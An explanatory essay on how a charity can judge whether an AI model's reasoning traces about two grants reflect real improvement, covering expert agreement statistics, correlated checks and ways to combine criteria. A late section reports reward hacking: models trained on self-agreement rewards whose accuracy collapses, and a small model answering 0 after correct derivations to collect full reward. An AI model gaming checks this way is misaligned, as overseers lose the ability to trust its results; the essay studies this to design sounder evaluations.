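The experts' disagreement about the weight of the lease is about a fact, the chance that the existing clinic would close when its lease ends and stay closed for the rest of the year. The charity also asked each of them to estimate that chance, and they answered 10%, 30%, 45%, 50% and 60%. On the charity's estimates, Grant B treats more patients when the chance is above 37.5%, and the three experts who gave higher figures are the three who said the lease was enough. The charity's other calculation allows for the new clinic opening late too, which raises the threshold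 to 56%, and only one expert's figure is above that. Experts who rate a consideration as decisive may not have checked whether the same problem affects the other option.

### Ideas that look new

Research on machine-written ideas shows that judgements of novelty can be unreliable. In a 2024 study, reviewers rated the model's ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty on average, and the human experts' ideas 4.84. The experts may not have offered their best ideas, since 37 of the 49 thought of theirs only after joining the study.

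In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then randomly assigned 43 of the ideas to researchers to carry out. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each on the experiments and wrote short papers about them. Other experts reviewed the papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Average score out of 10 | Before execution | After execution |
|---|---|---|
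| Novelty, model's ideas | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Novelty, human ideas | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Effectiveness, model's ideas | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Effectiveness, human ideas | 4.83 | 4.78 |

The scores of the model's ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on both measures. After execution, the model's ideas scored slightly lower than the human ones, but with only 43 ideas that difference could be due to chance.

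Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that the method would work. Reviewers of the papers saw the results and also noticed missing comparisons and high costs. That explains why scores for effectiveness fell, but not why scores for novelty did, since trying an idea doesn't make it less original. Perhaps the proposal reviewers rated ideas as novel when they merely seemed promising, or similarities to earlier work became easier to see in a full paper.

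The charity can't carry out both grants before choosing one. But it can ask the experts to write out what would happen month by month if the consideration were true, and only then to rate it. For the lease, they would have to say when the clinic closes, where its patients go and when it reopens. For the signal, they would say who does what after hearing about the grant.

Some ideas look new because reviewers don't recognize the source. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) gave 50 machine-written research documents to 13 experts and told them to assume the documents contained copied ideas and to look for the originals. The experts judged that 18 of the documents (36%) copied a method outright or borrowed much of it without credit. The original papers' authors confirmed 12 of these cases (24% of the 50 documents).

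Two of the confirmed cases were among the four examples published in the 2024 study. One used the term "resonance graph" for what the earlier paper called a "weighted adjacency matrix", and the rest of the method matched step by step. Gupta and Pruthi think the original reviewers missed the overlap because they were scoring novelty rather than searching for a source.

People who are told to expect copying may also overestimate it. In four cases, the researchers who wrote the supposed source lowered an expert's score by at least two points on the five-point scale. The experts didn't examine human-written proposals in the same way, so the study can't show that models copy more than people do.

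Finding the original paper is harder than recognizing that a proposal copies it. In a separate test with deliberately copied proposals, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified about 89% of the copies when they were also given the original paper. When they had to find it through an academic search engine, they identified 69% and 51%, respectively.

The charity should therefore have someone search the experts' notes for different wordings of each "novel" consideration, as it did with the trace. Four of the five experts wrote nothing about a signal, but all five might have written that the other district has no clinic, which may be all that "bold" means.

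### Measuring agreement

With only five experts, their reasons are more informative than their votes. When they split four to one, only six of the ten pairs of experts agree, and when they split three to two, only four do. Five people answering by coin flip would split at least four to one in three cases out of eight. If the experts were equally likely to accept the lease and the signal as true and relevant, a gap at least as large as four votes against two would appear in up to about a third of comparisons.

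With the full list of 20 considerations, the charity can measure how consistently the experts apply a question. The usual statistic is kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Kappa is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree as often as chance would predict. Suppose two experts both call 10 of the 20 considerations relevant and both call 5 irrelevant. They disagree on the other 5, of which the first expert calls 3 relevant and the second calls the remaining 2 relevant. They therefore agree on 75% of the list. The first expert calls 65% of the considerations relevant and the second 60%, so if their answers were unrelated, they would still agree 0.65 × 0.60 + 0.35 × 0.40 = 53% of the time. Kappa is (0.75 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53), or 0.47.

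Kappa can be low even when raters nearly always agree. If both experts accept 18 of 20 considerations and each accepts a different one of the remaining two, they agree on 90% of the list. But each says yes 95% of the time, so they would agree 90.5% of the time by chance, and kappa is slightly below zero. Such a list gives almost no evidence of whether the experts can tell relevant points from irrelevant ones. The charity should include some plainly irrelevant considerations and report the raw counts along with kappa.

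For more than two raters, Fleiss's kappa averages the agreement over all pairs of raters and calculates the expected agreement from the overall share of each answer. It should cover the whole list, because a kappa based on only the lease and the signal would be almost meaningless.

Experts may not agree much about plans whose results they haven't seen. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* used half of each idea's reviewers to pick the top and bottom quarters of the ideas. The other half put those ideas in the same group 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The figure was 71.9% for papers about language models submitted to a major conference in 2024. The charity's experts are also judging plans, so a low kappa wouldn't necessarily mean that the charity chose the wrong people.

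### Checklists written by experts

Experts can also write down in advance what good reasoning about a case should contain. For *MoReBench* (2025), 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote a checklist of at least 20 criteria for each of 1,000 moral dilemmas. They gave every criterion a weight from −3 to +3. A second expert then added, reworded or removed criteria, and the research team checked the result.

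In one dilemma, the strongest climber on a Himalayan expedition shows signs of altitude sickness. A response gets +3 for considering that this could mean the others are in danger too, and −3 for recommending that the team leave the climber behind.

The researchers applied the checklists to reasoning traces from 14 models, using another model as the grader. On average, the traces satisfied 52.7% of the criteria for identifying what matters, ranging from 32.1% to 69.1%. They satisfied 47.9% of the criteria for weighing considerations logically and 81.1% of those for avoiding harmful advice. For the closed models, the graded text was usually a summary of the trace, so some of the missing considerations may have been in the full trace.

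A checklist like this can show that a trace missed something, but it is poorly suited to recognizing a new consideration. Experts were told to include points that most good responses would contain and to leave out those specific to one line of argument. A trace would get no credit for finding a valid consideration that the experts had overlooked.

Two experts also independently graded responses to 100 of the dilemmas, and the paper reports a kappa of 0.75. A table in the appendix suggests lower agreement. It seems to score one expert against the other and gives a macro F1 of 0.749, the average of the accuracy scores for "met" and "not met". When two graders say "met" equally often, kappa is twice the macro F1 minus 1, which would be about 0.50 here. Both figures measure agreement about whether a response met a criterion, so two experts could agree that a trace mentions the lease and still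 disagree about whether the lease matters.

High-quality reasoning can also support either option. For 30 of the dilemmas, experts wrote strong arguments for both options, and the two sets got almost the same average scores, 0.53 and 0.55.

The researchers then replaced three models' own reasoning with these arguments. When the argument opposed a model's original choice, the model changed its choice in 80.7% to 92.3% of cases, depending on the model. When the argument supported that choice, the model changed it in only 1.3% to 9.6% of cases. (The paper's text gives the upper figure as 9.3%, and the text and the table list different models for one of the three.) The difference between the two rates ranged from about 79 to 83 percentage points across the models.

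So the models usually followed whichever argument they received, even though experts had written good ones for both sides. Each argument ended in a clear recommendation, and the models may have responded mostly to that rather than to the considerations. Either way, the charity can't conclude that B is the better grant just because experts would rate the model's reasoning highly, since equally good reasoning might have led the model to A.

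### When giving reasons makes a preference worse

Asking experts to explain their judgments can also make those judgments worse. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Wilson and Schooler had students taste and rate five strawberry jams that trained tasters had already ranked for a consumer magazine. Some students first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.11 with the trained tasters' ranking, compared with 0.55 for students who had not analysed their reasons.

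Wilson and Schooler propose that people settle on reasons that are easy to put into words and sound plausible, then adjust their preferences to fit. The charity suspects the model did something similar in the signal trace, where the phrase "sends a stronger signal" is easy to write but hard to connect to any patient.

The end date of a lease is easier to put into words than taste in jam, and the charity can check its reasons against a stated aim. The finding is therefore less worrying for judgments of truth and relevance than for judgments of weight, where an experienced clinic manager may judge the risk well without being able to fully explain why. The charity can record each expert's preferred grant before asking for any reasons, then ask again after the scoring. If an expert has switched, the charity should find out which consideration caused the change, as it would for the model.

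### Experts who reject what is new to them

One objection to relying on experts is that they may dismiss a consideration because they have never had to think about it. This may have happened in the charity's results. The health planner was the only expert who had not written down the lease, and the only one who didn't rate it true and relevant.

One case can't show that unfamiliarity was the cause. Across all 20 considerations, the charity could compare the ratings of experts who had written down a point with the ratings of those who hadn't. But even a consistent gap would be ambiguous, since experts may also leave out a point they have already judged irrelevant.

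The reviewers of research ideas appear to have had the opposite bias, since they tended to give higher overall scores to ideas they found novel. But researchers expect new ideas from one another, and people responsible for a clinic's money may be more cautious.

A better reply to the objection is that the charity can go beyond first reactions. Suppose the planner says a clinic can move within a month, so its patients would lose little. A clinic manager might answer that new premises need an inspection, which takes three months in their area. The planner can then accept this or point to a clinic that moved faster. If the planner still rejects the lease after answering the others' arguments, unfamiliarity no longer explains her rejection well. If the inspection changes her mind, her agreement counts for more than it would have at first, because she has tested the point against her own objection.

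Discussion can also produce agreement for bad reasons. The planner might give way because the managers are senior or because the meeting has lasted three hours. The charity should keep the original ratings, have the experts rate again in private, and ask anyone who changed a rating to name the fact or argument that persuaded them. If nobody can name one, the experts' agreement may itself be drift. When the disagreement depends on a fact the charity can check, such as whether the landlord intends to renew, the charity should check it before asking anyone to rate again.

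## Reaching a judgement when the criteria disagree

The experts disagreed about whether the lease was enough to justify a switch, and the model's results conflict too. Few fresh runs used the lease, but most continuations stayed with Grant B after a challenge. Before the charity can judge either trace, it has to decide which result should count for more when two conflict, and how much combined weight to give several results that agree.

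### A rare discovery against convergence

A rare consideration may be a misreading or a good point that is hard to find, and a majority vote can't distinguish the two. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* sampled 16 answers from each of three models to each of 150 competition problems. When the most common answer was wrong, the right one was among the 16 answers 43% of the time.

You can't tell which majorities to trust by how strongly they agree. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* tested two ways to predict when voting would do harm, agreement among a few samples and uncertainty about the next token, and both failed.

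Reading the reasoning works better than voting. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) examines grade-school mathematics problems on which several agents disagreed. Auditing their reasoning recovered the right answer in 65% of cases where only a minority had it, and kept the right answer in 97% of cases where the majority had it. At those rates, auditing beats voting if the minority is right in more than about 4% of these cases. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) explains that counting how many traces contain each step rarely helps, because a minority answer's steps appear in few traces and so score low.

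More reasoning of the same kind also changes little. In the study of overrides, the model made eight new attempts at each problem, and these replaced the majority answer only if enough of them agreed on another. When the model simply reasoned again, enough attempts rarely agreed. When it wrote programs instead and at least six had to agree, the programs corrected 2.6 answers per 100 cases and made no correct answer wrong.

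A rare consideration should therefore be accepted when a different kind of check supports it. The charity can check the lease against the contract and work out its effect on patient numbers. If it had no such check, the consideration's absence from the other runs would be a stronger reason to doubt it.

### Stability against openness to correction

A choice has little support if a weak argument overturns it, but it may be entrenched if no argument does. These two tests conflict only if the reviewer counts reversals without checking what caused them. In the lease trace, the model passed both because it mostly stayed with B after the challenge but returned to A when the landlord had signed a ten-year renewal.

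The conflict is harder to resolve when no fact could settle the matter. If the charity's aim were fairness between districts, a reviewer would have to judge whether an argument was strong before deciding whether a reversal showed openness or weakness, and that judgement already requires a view about the right grant. The charity should then record the result as unclear.

Stability alone is weak evidence. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports that inconsistent errors become rarer as models get larger, but errors that a model repeats across samples stay as common or become more common. All four types of detection method in the study performed poorly on these repeated errors.

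### Fresh-context endorsement against a long derivation

A new session might reject the 37.5% threshold for closure because it is stated in one sentence without the calculation, but it might also accept the full calculation only because of its length.

Length itself is some reason to distrust a derivation. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of being right, and errors are independent, the whole derivation is right only about 60% of the time.

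The charity can do this calculation in a spreadsheet, and a correct result should outweigh the new session's rejection. Someone still has to check that the formula fits the situation, because a spreadsheet can run without solving the right problem. If the derivation consists of judgements rather than arithmetic, the charity can have separate sessions check each step. It should treat the conclusion as no more certain than the least certain step.

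### Expert rejection against a checkable truth

If four of the five experts had called the lease consideration untrue, the charity could have read the contract, which would settle the date whatever the experts thought. But the experts might have been rejecting the forecast that the clinic would close, perhaps because they knew that landlords in the area nearly always renew, which the charity couldn't learn from the contract.

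The charity should therefore check each part of the consideration separately. It can get the date from the contract, and can tell from its stated aim whether losing patients within the year matters. It needs the experts mainly to judge the chance of closure. If an expert disputes something that a document seems to settle, the charity should ask which fact the document leaves out.

### Failure in other cases against a particular reason

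If a consideration fails in most matched pairs, the model may be using it only when it supports its choice. The consideration may also depend on circumstances that the other cases lack, as it did for the vaccination team that had already finished its work.

The philosopher W. D. Ross's view suggests how to separate these. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he accepted general principles about what counts for or against an act but didn't try to write principles without exceptions about what to do overall. Similarly, losing a building can generally count against a grant without always being decisive. A failed pair is most worrying when the lost time would clearly have been beneficial and the model's choice didn't change at all.

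### A correct answer reached for a bad reason

If the landlord refuses to renew, Grant B will be better, and the signal trace will have reached the better grant for a bad reason. Models also reach right answers through flawed reasoning in mathematics. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) used 32 problems that a baseline model had solved only with flawed reasoning. GPT-5 gave 29 right answers, 4 of them through flawed reasoning, and o4-mini gave 25, 12 of them through flawed reasoning. The problems were selected because they had produced this failure, so the usual rate is probably lower.

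A flaw matters only if it affects the answer. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) identified which steps each conclusion relied on and found that 79.6% of errors had no connection to the final answer, while another 6.0% fed into a right one. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a panel of models found about one defect per trace even when the answer was right. Those traces averaged only 0.17 fatal defects, compared with 2.31 fatal defects in traces with wrong answers.

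The charity could reasonably give the money to the new clinic in this case, since patients benefit whatever the model's reason was. But it shouldn't call the change an improvement, because the same reason would favor B if the landlord renewed the lease.

### Checks that share errors

Even when several checks agree, they may be repeating one mistake. A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result supports a consideration:

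likelihood ratio = chance of the result if the consideration is good / chance of the result if it is bad

Multiplying the earlier odds by this ratio gives the new odds. If a good consideration passes a check 75% of the time and a bad one passes 25% of the time, a pass has a ratio of 75% / 25% = 3. Three passes have a combined ratio of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 if the checks make independent errors. If the second and third checks always repeat the first one's result, the ratio stays at 3.

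For situations in between, suppose that all three checks share one result in some fraction of cases and are independent in the rest. The last column assumes a 25% chance, before any checks, that the consideration is good.

| Share of cases in which the checks copy one result | Ratio for three passes | Chance that the consideration is good |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27 | 90% |
| 10% | 11.6 | 80% |
| 50% | 4.4 | 60% |
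| 100% | 3 | 50% |

Copying in only a tenth of cases removes more than half of the ratio.

Convergence, stability and fresh-context endorsement all rely on the same model weights. If training left the model too optimistic about opening new clinics, all three could favor B for that reason. Matched pairs rely on those weights too. The experts don't, but they read the same prompt as the model, so any error in it that they can't recognize will affect their judgment too. The landlord's answer depends on neither the weights nor the prompt.

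The filler and deletion tests are meant to identify what changed this particular model's answer, so it is appropriate to run them on the same model, and shared weights are not a problem.

Using models from several companies doesn't remove the problem. The nine models in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* came from seven families. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

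### Judging tests without a gold standard

The charity has no gold standard (a test that researchers can treat as correct) for judging whether a change was an improvement, but psychologists and medical researchers have methods for working without one.

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959), Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring several qualities by several methods and comparing the correlations. Measurements of one quality by different methods should correlate (convergent validity), and they should correlate more strongly with each other than with measurements of other qualities (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies the idea to 56 AI benchmarks by comparing how they rank models.

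The charity could have both the model and the experts rate the relevance and weight of the 20 considerations. Suppose the model's relevance ratings correlate at 0.6 with the experts' relevance ratings, but at 0.9 with its own weight ratings. The model is then probably giving each consideration one overall rating instead of judging relevance and weight separately.

Convergence is the easier condition to meet. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) reports 360 tests of personality ratings for simulated users. Ratings of the same trait by different methods correlated significantly in 99% of tests, but only 68% also met both discriminant conditions.

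Other methods estimate each test's error rate from patterns of agreement. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) develops one for patient records whose true contents are unknown. The method starts with a rough estimate of the truth and uses it to estimate each observer's errors. It then estimates the truth again, giving reliable observers more weight, and repeats these steps until the estimates settle.

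Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, use two tests in two populations where the condition is not equally common. In the charity's terms, let p be the share of considerations that are good, Se the share of good ones that a check passes, and Sp the share of bad ones that it rejects. Then

chance that both checks pass = Se₁ × Se₂ × p + (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂) × (1 − p)

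The other three combinations of results have similar formulas. Each population gives three independent proportions, so two populations give six. That is enough to estimate the six unknowns: Se and Sp for each check, and p for each population.

Hui and Walter applied this method to two skin tests for tuberculosis. They estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases, close to the 3.0% and 3.3% missed among 362 patients with laboratory-proven tuberculosis. The method worked well there, although the proven cases came from the same study as one of the populations.

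The charity's checks don't meet the assumptions.

| What the method assumes | Why this fails for the charity |
|---|---|
| The checks' errors are independent once the truth is fixed | Three of the checks question the same weights |
| Each check has the same error rates in both populations | A plausible bad consideration is harder to reject than an obvious one |
| Every item has a definite yes-or-no answer | Whether the lease is weighty enough depends on uncertain estimates |
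| There are many items | The charity has 20 considerations, while Hui and Walter had results for 1,877 people |

The first failure does the most damage. If two checks always agreed, Hui and Walter's method would estimate both error rates as zero, even if both checks were often wrong. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, a model that assumed independence underestimated the total error rate in all 42 settings. Dawid and Skene's method and accuracy-weighted voting recovered at most 11% of the accuracy that the nine judges lost through shared errors.

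*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) shows that if errors can depend on each other in any way, the same pattern of agreement is compatible with any share of items being truly positive, from 0% to 100%. Outside checks can narrow this range. If the charity verified that at least 80% of the considerations passing all three model-based checks are good, and 40% pass, then at least 32% of all its considerations are good.

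The charity should still allow for its experts being wrong. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found in simulations that wrongly assuming independence biases the results, but does much less harm than treating an imperfect test as a gold standard.

### Three ways to combine the criteria

A weighted sum scores a trace on each criterion, multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. It is quick to apply to thousands of traces, makes the trade-offs explicit and doesn't let one poor score decide the judgement. But high scores on other criteria can compensate for a false premise.

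With equal weights, the lease scores 1 for validity, 0.20 for convergence, 0.85 for stability, 0.75 for fresh contexts, 0.80 for matched pairs and 0.80 for experts, a total of 4.4. If the model falsely believed that clinic leases can never be renewed, that belief could score 0 for validity, 1 on each of the four criteria tested by questioning the model, and 0.4 for experts, which is also a total of 4.4.

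The choice of weights is also hard to defend. *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading* (Boyer Kassem, 2026) recalls Thomas Kuhn's argument that scientists can share criteria such as accuracy and simplicity but reasonably weigh them differently. *Theory choice and social choice* (Okasha, 2011) went further by applying Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting. If the criteria only rank the theories, and there are at least three theories, no rule for combining the rankings meets a short list of plausible conditions. Critics reply that the theorem assumes the criteria could produce any set of rankings, which may not be true of real criteria. *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* proposes avoiding the problem by grading theories on every criterion in the same terms.

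The reviewer follows a fixed order, first ruling out noise and irrelevant causes, then testing causation, and then applying the other criteria. This keeps the reviewer from crediting a persuasive late sentence with a change it didn't cause. *Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models* (2025) describes a similar distinction between minimal criteria that a theory has to meet and qualities that are merely desirable.

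A weak test at the start can reject a real improvement. An effect that a 20-sample test detects 83% of the time would pass three such tests in a row only 57% of the time if their errors were independent. An unclear result should therefore lead to more samples, not rejection. A consideration that fails can still be worth investigating. The same paper notes that scientists may reasonably pursue a theory before it meets even the minimal criteria. Similarly, the charity could call the landlord whatever the causal tests show.

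A profile lists the result for each criterion without combining them into a total. This keeps conflicts visible and lets readers apply their own weights, but it doesn't produce a decision, and a reader can pick the row that supports the grant they already favor.

The charity checks noise, irrelevant causes, causation, validity and weight in that fixed order, because its definition of improvement requires passing all of them. It reports the results on the other criteria as a profile. Those results can give it reason to revisit an earlier question, but they can't make up for a failure on one.

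### When a model is trained to pass

Training can teach a model to pass a check without having a good reason. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) rewarded a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. After extended training, the reward suddenly rose while accuracy on separate test problems collapsed.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small model that worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a problem about a wheel after deriving the right formula. It received the full reward each time because all its attempts gave the same answer.

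Safeguards can monitor whether right answers are disappearing from the votes, but the reward still comes from the model's own answers, as *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out. The other criteria could fail in similar ways. A model trained for stability could learn to ignore corrections, and one trained on expert approval could learn to write persuasively. Once good and bad considerations pass a criterion equally often, the likelihood ratio of a pass is 1, so passing is no longer evidence that a consideration is good.

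A weighted sum is especially vulnerable, because the model can increase the total by raising whichever score is easiest. A fixed order gives more protection only if training doesn't target its first tests. A model rewarded for passing the deletion test could learn to put its whole decision into one sentence. The charity should therefore ask the provider which checks it used in training and rely more on facts from outside the model.

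### The two traces together

| Check | Lease trace | Signal trace |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh runs choosing B | 5 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Where the choice moved | At the late sentence | Gradually |
| Choosing B with the real text, and with filler | 16 and 5 of 20 | 12 and 10 of 20 |
| Choosing B with the late sentence, and without it | 16 and 6 of 20 | 12 and 11 of 20 |
| Valid for the task | Yes | No stated link to patients |
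| Already counted | No sign of it | Probably |
| Weighty enough | If the chance of closure is above 37.5%, or 56% with a possible delay to B | No |
| Fresh runs using it, and how many of those chose B | 4 and 4 | 7 and 2 |
| Choosing B after the challenge, and after the added fact | 17 and 2 of 20 | 9 and 8 of 20 |
| New sessions choosing B with it, and with an irrelevant sentence | 15 and 7 of 20 | 8 and 7 of 20 |
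| Matched pairs passed | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Experts calling it true and relevant, and decisive | 4 and 3 of 5 | 2 and 1 of 5 |
| **Judgement** | **Real consideration, too weak to justify the change** | **Undetermined** |

The lease sentence changed the model's choice, and the consideration it raises is valid and apparently new. Whether it justifies the switch depends on the patient estimates. The experts put the chance of closure at 39% on average. At that probability, Grant A would treat 1,776 patients, more than Grant B's 1,500 once the possible delay is included. On these estimates, the model found a real problem with Grant A but gave it too much weight.

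The model-based checks didn't reveal this. Most continuations stayed with B even after the charity pointed out that the new clinic would need a building too. If the model gives that point too little weight, further tests of the same model could repeat the error.

The signal trace isn't an improvement, because it contains no valid new consideration. Calling it drift would require evidence that something in the text systematically favors B. The share choosing B rose through the trace, but some rise was expected because the charity picked this trace for ending on B. The signal had no clear effect in the filler test, the deletion test or new sessions. The change could be due to chance or to drift from another cause, and the charity can disregard it without knowing which.

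### Which results would alter the judgement

The table changes one result at a time and leaves the rest as they are.

| Trace | Changed result | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Lease | The landlord refuses to renew and the clinic can't move | Improvement |
| Lease | The new clinic already has a building | Undetermined, since A treats 1,776 patients and B 1,800 |
| Lease | The model misread the prompt, and the lease has ten years left | Drift |
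| Lease | Deleting the sentence leaves 16 choosing B | Undetermined until the charity regenerates the later text |
| Lease | No fresh run uses the lease | No change |
| Lease | Only 9 continuations stay with B after the challenge | No change |
| Lease | Only 7 new sessions choose B | No change |
| Lease | It passes only 3 matched pairs | No change |
| Lease | Only 1 expert calls it true and relevant | No change, unless the experts supply a fact that alters the estimates |
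| Signal | Only 3 choose B with filler, instead of 10 | Drift |
| Signal | The prompt names donors who would pay for more treatment this year | Undetermined, since the signal still has no clear effect on the choice |

If the landlord refused to renew, the improvement wouldn't count as drift just because convergence was poor or the score in new sessions was low. But several poor results together would be a reason to repeat the deletion and filler tests, since the original effect might have been a fluke.

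The judgement on the lease is sensitive to the chance that the new clinic opens late, which is only the charity's guess. If the experts' average of 39% is right, B is better only when that chance is below 4%, but if their median of 45% is right, B is better whenever it is below 20%. Asking whether premises are available in the other district or calling the landlord could therefore change the judgement.
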